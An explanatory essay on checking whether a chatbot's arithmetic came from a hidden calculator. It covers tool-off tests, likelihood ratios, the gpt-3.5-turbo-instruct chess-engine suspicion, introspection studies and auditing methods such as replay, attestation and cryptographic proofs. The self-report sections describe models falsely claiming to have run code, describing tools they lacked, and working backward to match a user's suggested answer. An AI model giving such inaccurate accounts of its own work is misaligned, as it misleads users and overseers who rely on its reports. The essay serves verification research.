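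Neither method looks for an unreported calculator. Sun and colleagues propose auditing tool calls, but they worry that vendors will report too many. A vendor hiding a calculator would report too few, which might lower the bill too little for the user to notice.

Switching the tools off is probably the most useful outside test. The tester sends the same random problems to the same model with and without tools, in mixed order, and compares the scores. If accuracy falls sharply without tools, the tools were probably doing some of the arithmetic. However, a model that can calculate may still score badly because it keeps trying to call the missing tool, as with the Qwen model that learned to play Countdown with a calculator.

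If accuracy stays the same, the model probably doesn't need those tools for these problems, though it might still use them when they are available. The result depends on the vendor turning the tools off and not running an undeclared calculator. Asking the model is no substitute for this test, because rhyannonjoy found that it often overstated the number of sources it had cited.

### How much right and wrong answers count

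Suppose that a system answers 20 long multiplication problems correctly. How strongly this favours a calculator depends on how well the system would have done without one. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(20 right with a calculator) / P(20 right without one)

If a calculator always gives the right answer, the top of the fraction is 1. Suppose that the model without tools is right 60% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The ratio is then:

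1 / 0.6^20 ≈ 27,000

The results favour a calculator by about 27,000 to 1. But if the model can use hidden written reasoning and is then right 99.9% of the time, the ratio is:

1 / 0.999^20 ≈ 1.02

The tester can now learn almost nothing from the same 20 answers. The system would have to get about 3,000 problems right in a row before the evidence favoured a calculator by even 20 to 1.

A tester usually has to consider all these possibilities together. Suppose a calculator, hidden reasoning and unaided arithmetic seem equally likely at first. After 20 right answers, the chances are about 50.5% for a calculator, 49.5% for hidden reasoning and 0.002% for unaided arithmetic. The test has nearly ruled out unaided arithmetic but has barely helped the tester choose between the other two.

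A wrong answer can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a system with a calculator makes a mistake once in 10,000 problems, perhaps by miscopying a number. The table compares it with one that has no calculator.

| System without a calculator | One right answer favours a calculator by | One wrong answer favours this system by |
|---|---|---|
| Internal arithmetic, 60% accurate | 1.67 to 1 | 4,000 to 1 |
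| Hidden written reasoning, 99.9% accurate | 1.0009 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

A right answer is only weak evidence that the system called a calculator, because systems without one are often right too. A wrong answer is stronger evidence that it didn't, because wrong answers are very rare with a calculator and much more common without one. If a system without a calculator would be right 60% of the time, a tester would need about 16 right answers to cancel out one wrong answer. If it would be right 99.9% of the time, the tester would need about 2,600.

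This reasoning assumes that the system uses its calculator every time. If it skips the calculator for one problem in a hundred and is only 60% accurate on those, it makes about 41 mistakes in 10,000 problems instead of one. A wrong answer is then only about 98 times as likely from a system without a calculator as from this one. Sketchpad skipped its sheet about that often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution also made mistakes because it didn't use its tool. A single mistake can therefore show that a calculator probably didn't produce that answer, but not that the system never uses one.

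The calculation also depends on knowing how accurate the model is without a calculator. Testers can measure this for an open-weight model. For a closed model, they have to trust that the setting for turning off its tools works, or use a figure measured on another model, which may be much weaker.

### The suspected chess engine

People had a similar argument about chess in November 2024. The blogger Dynomight had found that most language models played terribly, but an older OpenAI model called gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. After *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* appeared on the discussion site Hacker News, some users suspected that OpenAI had given this model special treatment. One suggested that it recognised chess games and passed them to an engine, a conventional program that searches for good moves.

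Nicholas Carlini had already tested the model's chess in 2023. He gave it the record of a game, headed with the names of two world champions as the players, and asked it to continue the text with the next move. He played a few dozen games that reached positions nobody had recorded online, and the model still played very well. That is good evidence against simple recall of old games. But a chess engine would also handle new positions, so the test can't rule one out. Testing a model on long random sums can likewise rule out memorised answers but not a calculator.

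A better test was to see whether other models could play as well under the right conditions. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct simply continues text, whereas most of the other models expect chat messages. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Dynomight came to think that this difference explained much of the gap. With carefully designed prompts, GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, came close to the older model's level, so there was much less need for a secret engine to explain the results.

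The format was only part of the explanation. Among models from other companies, those that continue text had much less of an advantage over chat models. One suggestion in the discussion on *Rauno's Shortform* was that OpenAI had trained its models on an unusually large amount of chess, perhaps 1% to 4% of all documents. If so, the model's skill came from training, though OpenAI may have aimed that training at chess.

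The model's mistakes also suggest that it wasn't using a chess engine. According to the same discussion, the model played at about 1,800 Elo, the level of a good club player, while the best engines easily beat world champions. OpenAI could have used a deliberately weakened engine, but it would have had little reason to if it wanted to impress people. These results make an engine unlikely but don't rule one out, because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect what ran on its servers.

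The tester's own software can also skew the results. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) pointed out that some of the tests allowed models to choose only legal moves. If an engine had supplied the list of legal moves with the best ones first, a model that favoured the top of the list would have seemed to play well. The reader had no evidence that this had happened. A similar mistake could spoil an arithmetic test if, for example, the tester's gateway added a calculator or the prompt accidentally included the answer.

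## Can a model say how it got its answer?

A model can't reliably say how it got its answer. Asking is the simplest way to find out whether a chatbot used a calculator, but models sometimes describe tools they don't have and methods they didn't follow. Researchers have found some evidence that models can report on their own internal states, but that evidence doesn't cover arithmetic or tool use.

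### Code that never ran

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Transluce, reports tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tools, so it couldn't run code. Among more than 1,000 conversations, Transluce found 71 in which the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop. It also found 352 cases in which the model gave a detailed justification for code it had not run.

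The claim about the laptop is obviously false. "I ran this in Python" is harder to judge because the released version of o3 could run Python, so the sentence could be true in ChatGPT and false in Transluce's tests. Transluce was looking for false claims, so its counts don't show how often ordinary users encountered them. OpenAI no longer offers the model.

Training a model to use tools may encourage it to claim it ran code when it didn't. If many of its training examples contain code that really ran, the model becomes likely to say it ran code even when it has no tool for doing so. The Qwen model trained on Countdown similarly kept calling a calculator that wasn't available. A model may also be unable to check its account of how it got an answer. If the vendor removes the hidden reasoning before the user's next question, the model can see only its finished answer.

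### Claude's explanations

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum with its internal calculation. They asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced the calculation in this conversation, they found that the model had combined a rough estimate with a last-digit lookup, as it did when given the sum alone, instead of using the school method it described.

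The explanation is correct as arithmetic, and it partly matches the real mechanism, since both use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. The traced circuit has no carrying step, although the tracing could have missed one elsewhere in the network.

In another test, the model had to work out cos(23423) as one step of a longer problem. Its written working described using a calculator, which it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they add that their method could have missed a calculation. The model might, for example, have favoured certain digits because cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

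The researchers then gave the model a similar problem along with an answer, 4, that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. The problem required multiplying a cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of about 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those instead. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a user who checked it roughly might have wrongly concluded that the model had calculated it.

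Some explanations were accurate. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones, and it still found that the square root of 64 is 8 when the user suggested a wrong answer. The written steps looked equally reasonable in both problems, so a reader couldn't have told from the text alone which ones the model had followed.

### Why the explanation and the mechanism differ

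A model learns to add and to explain addition from different examples. It can predict "95" after "36 + 59 =" with any weights that give the right number, but to predict an explanation it has to match what people usually write, which is about carrying. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this as a reason for Claude's mistaken account of how it adds.

Ordinary training does not tie a model's explanation of its arithmetic to the method it used. Suppose two models add 36 and 59 correctly, one by columns and the other by rotation. If both then write that they carried the 1, next-token training treats them identically, because it compares only their words with the training text. Reinforcement learning wouldn't help either if the grader checked only whether the explanation was sound mathematics, because rewarding an accurate account requires information about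 the method the model used.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' explanations with those people gave in psychology experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977. The people confidently gave reasons for their choices that weren't the real causes. Models do the same in their written reasoning. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

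### Evidence that models can report internal states

The best-known evidence on the other side is from Lindsey (2026), who was also lead author on the Claude 3.5 Haiku study. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model could report an internal state that the experimenter had created. Lindsey recorded the model's internal values as it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of the word's concept. He added this to the model's internal values during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

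A reply counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept, and detected the injection before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, a model could infer from its own writing about dust that "dust" had been injected. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never reported one.

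To check whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions, and its yes answers didn't increase. However, he had explained in the main prompt that someone might inject thoughts. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 injections produced a reply that suggested awareness of the concept.

In another experiment, closer to the question of who produced an answer, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of the model's reply. In the next turn, Claude Opus 4.1 normally described the word as an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread earlier, the model described the word as its own. Its response evidently depended on some trace of what it had been about to write, and not only on the text.

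*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports the view that such reports depend on internal states. It changes a model's hidden values while keeping the visible text the same, and finds that this affects the model's reports.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately. Reporting weights is closer to explaining a calculation than noticing an injected word is. But the models may have been recalling facts about themselves that they stored during training, rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

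### Noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting an injection shows introspection, because a model might detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its internal values. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to distinguish an injection from the prompt's influence. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the internal values get too large could also pass a basic detection test without having self-knowledge.

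Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no detection at all in eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered part of a model's computation in some runs, left it alone in others, and asked each time whether anything had changed. His main measure compares the model's "something changed" scores in the two kinds of run:

AUROC = P(altered run scores higher) + ½ P(both score the same)

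A model that always says yes gets 0.5, the same as one that guesses. Over 11,216 paired trials, the result was about 0.5007.

A linear probe could still detect the changes inside the models, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes. After he fine-tuned a model to report this kind of change, it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, although it had not been trained on those specific changes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence after an alteration, and this confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

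These results don't directly contradict Lindsey's, because Claude Opus 4.1 is much more capable than any model Ferrara tested, and the two researchers made different changes and asked different questions. Together, the results suggest that the ability is weak or absent in small models and unreliable in at least one large one. Ferrara's fine-tuned model also shows that developers can train a model to report an internal event if they know the correct answer.

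None of these experiments tested whether a model can report how it calculated something or whether it called a tool. Noticing "bread" requires access to one strong, artificial signal, whereas describing how it did an addition would require access to a procedure spread over many layers. Lindsey himself cites models' descriptions of their calculations as an example of inaccurate self-reports.

Sah's circuits would allow a direct test. Researchers could take sums that the modified Granite model gets right with the inserted adder both on and off, and ask it each time how it got the answer. The conversation would be the same up to that point, but the mechanism would differ. If the explanations didn't change with the mechanism, they wouldn't be based on it.

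### How much weight to give a self-report

A model asked whether it used a tool can read the record of the call, which normally stays in its input, whereas describing its internal arithmetic would require introspection. Its answer about the tool may therefore be accurate, as long as the vendor's software keeps the record in the conversation and the model has no hidden instruction to conceal it.

If a complete log exists, there is little reason to rely on the model's account. A vendor's log may have gaps, but a recorded calculator call should still outweigh the model's denial. If the model claims a call that the log doesn't show, either the claim is false or the log is incomplete. That is a reason to look more closely, including at web searches that may be calculator hacking.

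Without a log, the value of a model's claim depends on how often the model would make it falsely. Suppose a model says "I used a calculator" after 90% of the sums for which it used one and 30% of those for which it didn't. The claim favours a calculator by only 0.9/0.3, or 3 to 1. If the model says "I didn't use a calculator" the rest of the time, that claim favours unaided calculation by 0.7/0.1, or 7 to 1. If the model said "I used a calculator" 90% of the time in both cases, the user could learn nothing from either claim.

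These rates are invented, and a user can't measure the real ones without knowing when the system used its calculator. A developer could measure them through an API with a log that reliably records calculator use, but the rates might be different in a chatbot. Asking the model ten times doesn't provide ten times the evidence, because one habit from training could produce all ten replies.

The 352 justifications in Transluce's study show that extra detail shouldn't make a claim more convincing. Detail can still make a claim easier to test. If a model says it ran a program, the user can ask for the code and run it. If the result differs from the model's, the model either didn't run that code or misreported its output. A matching result is weaker evidence, because the model could have written a working program but got the answer some other way.

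A tool log doesn't show how the network itself computes an answer, and a model's own explanation is almost no evidence of that either. A model trained on human explanations would probably describe carrying, as Claude did, whether or not it carried. A model's statement that nobody programmed it to do arithmetic is also weak evidence, because it may have learned that sentence from descriptions of language models. The modified Granite could produce the same statement with Sah's hand-coded adder running inside it.

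## What evidence could a vendor supply?

A vendor could in principle prove that a particular set of weights produced an answer and that no calculator supplied the digits. Other evidence is easier to produce but requires more trust in the vendor. The table lists the kinds of evidence from most trust required to least.

| Evidence | What the user still has to trust | What it would show about one answer |
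|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The vendor's honesty and its knowledge of its own system | Nothing beyond the vendor's word |
| Documented tool-free setting | That the servers follow the setting | That no calculator ran |
| Complete tool log | That the log leaves nothing out | Which digits came from other software |
| Access for an outside auditor | The auditor, and that the vendor handed over the real weights and records | Whether the weights give the answer without a tool |
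| Trusted hardware | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the code | Which program produced the answer |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the checking software | That the committed weights give this answer for this input |

### Statements, settings and logs

A vendor could supply a written statement that names the model version and the product, and says that no calculator, code or search tool runs at any point, including during hidden reasoning. This is better than "Our model does its own arithmetic", which a vendor could say about a system that uses a calculator only for long numbers. The more specific statement would take almost no effort to provide, and customers could hold the vendor to it if it turned out to be false.

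A vendor could provide and document a setting that turns off all tools. Users could then compare the system's accuracy with and without tools, though they would still have to trust the vendor to turn the tools off. OpenAI's API comes close to having such a setting, but the documentation would also need to cover tools that users can't see, such as a calculator inside a search service.

A complete log is valuable because the model generates a tool call, but other software inserts the result. A full transcript can therefore mark every token as generated or inserted. For 7482 × 5928, it might contain:

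1. the user's question (inserted)
2. the model's request to the calculator (generated)
3. the calculator's result, 44353296 (inserted)
4. the model's answer, 44353296 (generated)

All four log entries together show that the model copied the digits, but without the second and third, it would appear to have calculated the answer itself. The log also has to include hidden prompts and reasoning, because either could contain the result. An auditor who has the weights can test whether a log is complete by running it through the model again.

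### Which model is behind the interface?

That test works only if the auditor has the weights that the service really uses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to check this, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied to commercial services. The tester collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, both from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and calculates a distance:

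distance = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

P is the set of replies from the trusted copy, and Q is the set from the service. S is the average number of positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to 0.

The test detected compressed or watermarked versions of open-weight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An audit cost less than $1. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

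A vendor can defeat the test by cheating only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied 20% of the replies. Honest services can also look suspicious, because differences in software and hardware change the output.

Researchers have since applied identity tests to closed models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models, including several GPT and Claude models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' method on unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's, but it warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful. For a closed model, outsiders have to use the vendor's own service as the trusted copy, so they can catch a dishonest reseller but not a vendor that gives every customer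 the same hidden calculator.

An identity test, which compares a vendor's system with a trusted copy of the model, could reveal a hidden calculator if the prompts were long multiplications and the copy ran without tools. The calculator would remove the model's usual mistakes, so the two sets of answers would differ. An auditor with access to a closed model's weights could run this comparison, but it can't show how the system got one particular answer.

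### Replaying a transcript

An auditor can't expect a second run to match the first exactly. Computers round decimals slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a tiny difference can change which token the model produces. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which one Qwen3 model produced 80 different outputs to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always took the highest-scoring token. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's account of its own service, proposes a way for a vendor to remove this variation, so that any difference between two runs shows that something went wrong. Other methods allow for some numerical noise.

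One of these methods, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), takes a fingerprint of the model's internal values as it writes. The server records the 128 largest values in the last layer after every 32 tokens and compresses them to 258 bytes. The auditor then runs the whole text through the model in one go, which is much faster than generating it, and checks whether the values roughly match. In tests with models of up to 70 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a prompt to be harder to detect.

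*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run whose organisers used TOPLOC to check work that outside contributors did on computers the organisers didn't control. A chatbot vendor would instead be letting others check its own work.

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of each token instead. The random part of that choice comes from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can repeat it. Each token in the log gets this score:

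score = [ℓ(*b*) + *T* · *g*(*b*)] − [ℓ(*c*) + *T* · *g*(*c*)]

Here *c* is the token in the log and *b* is the token that the auditor's run prefers. ℓ is a token's logit, *g* is the random noise from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. The score is 0 when both runs choose the same token, as they did for more than 98% of tokens. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed version of it. The largest model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 30 billion parameters. On that model, the method sometimes missed very small changes when the auditor used different hardware.

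Suppose a vendor deletes the calculator call and its result from the log for 7482 × 5928. If the model can't do this multiplication without a calculator, it will give higher probability to other digits in the replay, and some of the scores will be large. The answer has eight tokens if the model writes one digit per token. If honest replays disagree with the log on 2% of tokens, independently, only about one in 2,400 honest eight-token answers would have three or more disagreements. The replay wouldn't reveal a deleted calculator call for 36 + 59, because the model would produce 95 with or without a calculator.

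A fingerprint from the original run could reveal even that deletion, because an inserted result changes the model's later internal values. But a dishonest vendor could delete the result, run the shortened text through the model and record a new fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that the text and internal values are consistent, and that a vendor could get a perfect score with text the model never generated.

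A successful replay shows that the weights would have given the answer without a calculator. That is usually enough for someone who wants to know whether the model can calculate, but the replay can't show that no calculator ran originally. If the log includes the hidden reasoning, the auditor can also see whether the model wrote out its working.

Both methods require the weights, so an ordinary customer can use them only on open-weight models. For a closed model, the vendor would have to give access to an auditor, who should choose which replies to replay. If 1% of replies contained a detectable deletion, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

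### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a report about what is running there. This signed report is called an attestation. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The server loads the program and the weights into the sealed area, where the vendor's staff can't read or change them.
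2. The hardware computes hashes of what it loaded and signs them with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of a program that someone has inspected.
4. The user sends the question over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area, so the answer has to come from that program.

The hashes commit the vendor to the program and the weights without revealing the weights. If the inspected program contains no calculator and can't contact other software, the user knows the answer came from the model. If the program allows tools, it can sign a log that the vendor's staff can't edit. But if nobody outside the company has inspected the program, the hashes show only that it hasn't changed since the last report.

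Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed area slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, it reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3%, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, it reduced speed by about 15%.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it doesn't cover Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. But the chip maker has less reason than the vendor to lie about a chatbot's arithmetic, so moving trust there still helps the user.

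### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either company. In a zero-knowledge proof, the person checking it learns that a claim is true but nothing else about the secret data behind it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure for language models:

1. The vendor publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights. The commitment is a short string that the vendor computes from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from it, and the vendor can't later switch to different weights without breaking it.
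2. The user sends a prompt, and the vendor returns an answer with a proof.
3. The user's software checks the proof against the architecture, the prompt, the answer and the commitment. It accepts only if weights that match the commitment make this architecture produce this answer from this prompt.

The check can be much quicker than the original calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If a vendor claims that A × B = C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether:

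A(B*r*) = C*r*

Multiplying a table by a list takes far less work than multiplying two tables. If C contains an error, a random *r* from a large enough range will almost certainly reveal it. Proof systems for language models use a more elaborate related test called sumcheck, which also works when the verifier can't see the tables.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) introduced a system, also called zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Later papers disagree about whether that figure is the time to produce the proof or to check it. It must be the time to produce it, because *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model and needed 388 seconds to produce a proof but only 2.4 seconds to check it.

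Proofs have since become much cheaper. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that proving 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and cost about 6 cents. That is still more than 40 times as long as computing the tokens without a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times among published systems whose developers report a baseline.

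According to Solberg, Anthropic has built a system called FlashProve that can prove a model's output while keeping the weights secret. Anthropic tested it on Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in these sources, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The test doesn't show that Anthropic attaches proofs to Claude's answers. By default, each proof covers only one token, so an answer of several tokens would need several proofs or a looser optional check.

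Most of these systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but changes the model. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version ranked the same next token highest as the original did at 86.3% of positions. A single changed token can make a sum wrong, so the vendor would have to serve the whole-number version to users for the proofs to apply.

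Song's design works with the ordinary model and checks random samples of the calculation. It is described in a single-author preprint, whose main full test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With the default settings, a reply can pass even if other software supplied nearly half of its tokens. That is acceptable for catching a vendor that secretly uses a cheaper model, but other software could also supply an eight-digit product in a long reply and stay far below the limit.

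The design also treats tool results as part of the secret data, so the user can't tell from a valid proof whether a hidden calculator supplied the answer. Song doesn't try to prove that tool results are correct. To rule out a calculator, the vendor would have to prove an additional public claim, such as that the hidden transcript contains no inserted tool results. This seems feasible because the design already labels tool results separately from other text.

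Even a perfect proof of this kind wouldn't show that the model learned arithmetic. For example, Gong and colleagues construct weights, without training, that hide a small model inside a larger one. The vendor can run the small model with less compute and still produce valid proofs for the large one. Sah's modified Granite could likewise pass with its hand-coded adder, because the proof ties the answer to the weights, not to how the weights were produced. Proofs of training, such as those in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), address that separately.

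### Why vendors keep their traces secret

Vendors have commercial reasons to limit what they reveal. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers showed that outsiders could use it to reconstruct a model's full list of token scores. Competitors could also use complete reasoning traces as training examples. According to Song, a provider would also want to protect hidden prompts, tool templates, and other customers' requests processed in the same batch.

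Badly designed evidence can leak secrets too. Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends the current system only for open-weight models.

These are good reasons to hide the text of the reasoning, but much weaker reasons to hide that a calculator ran. A log entry for 7482 × 5928 contains the user's numbers and their product, and a competitor could learn nothing about the weights from those. In a harder problem, the tool's inputs might reveal how the model approached it. The vendor could then publish only the tool's name and the number of calls, and let an auditor see the rest in confidence.

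A vendor could reasonably object that proving every answer takes too much computation. Gong and colleagues explain that it can answer immediately and produce proofs later, only for the replies an auditor selects. The objection is weaker for trusted hardware, which slowed a busy server only slightly in tests by Cai and colleagues, though the vendor would need suitable chips and would have to let someone inspect its code. Reporting a count of tool calls would take almost no extra work.
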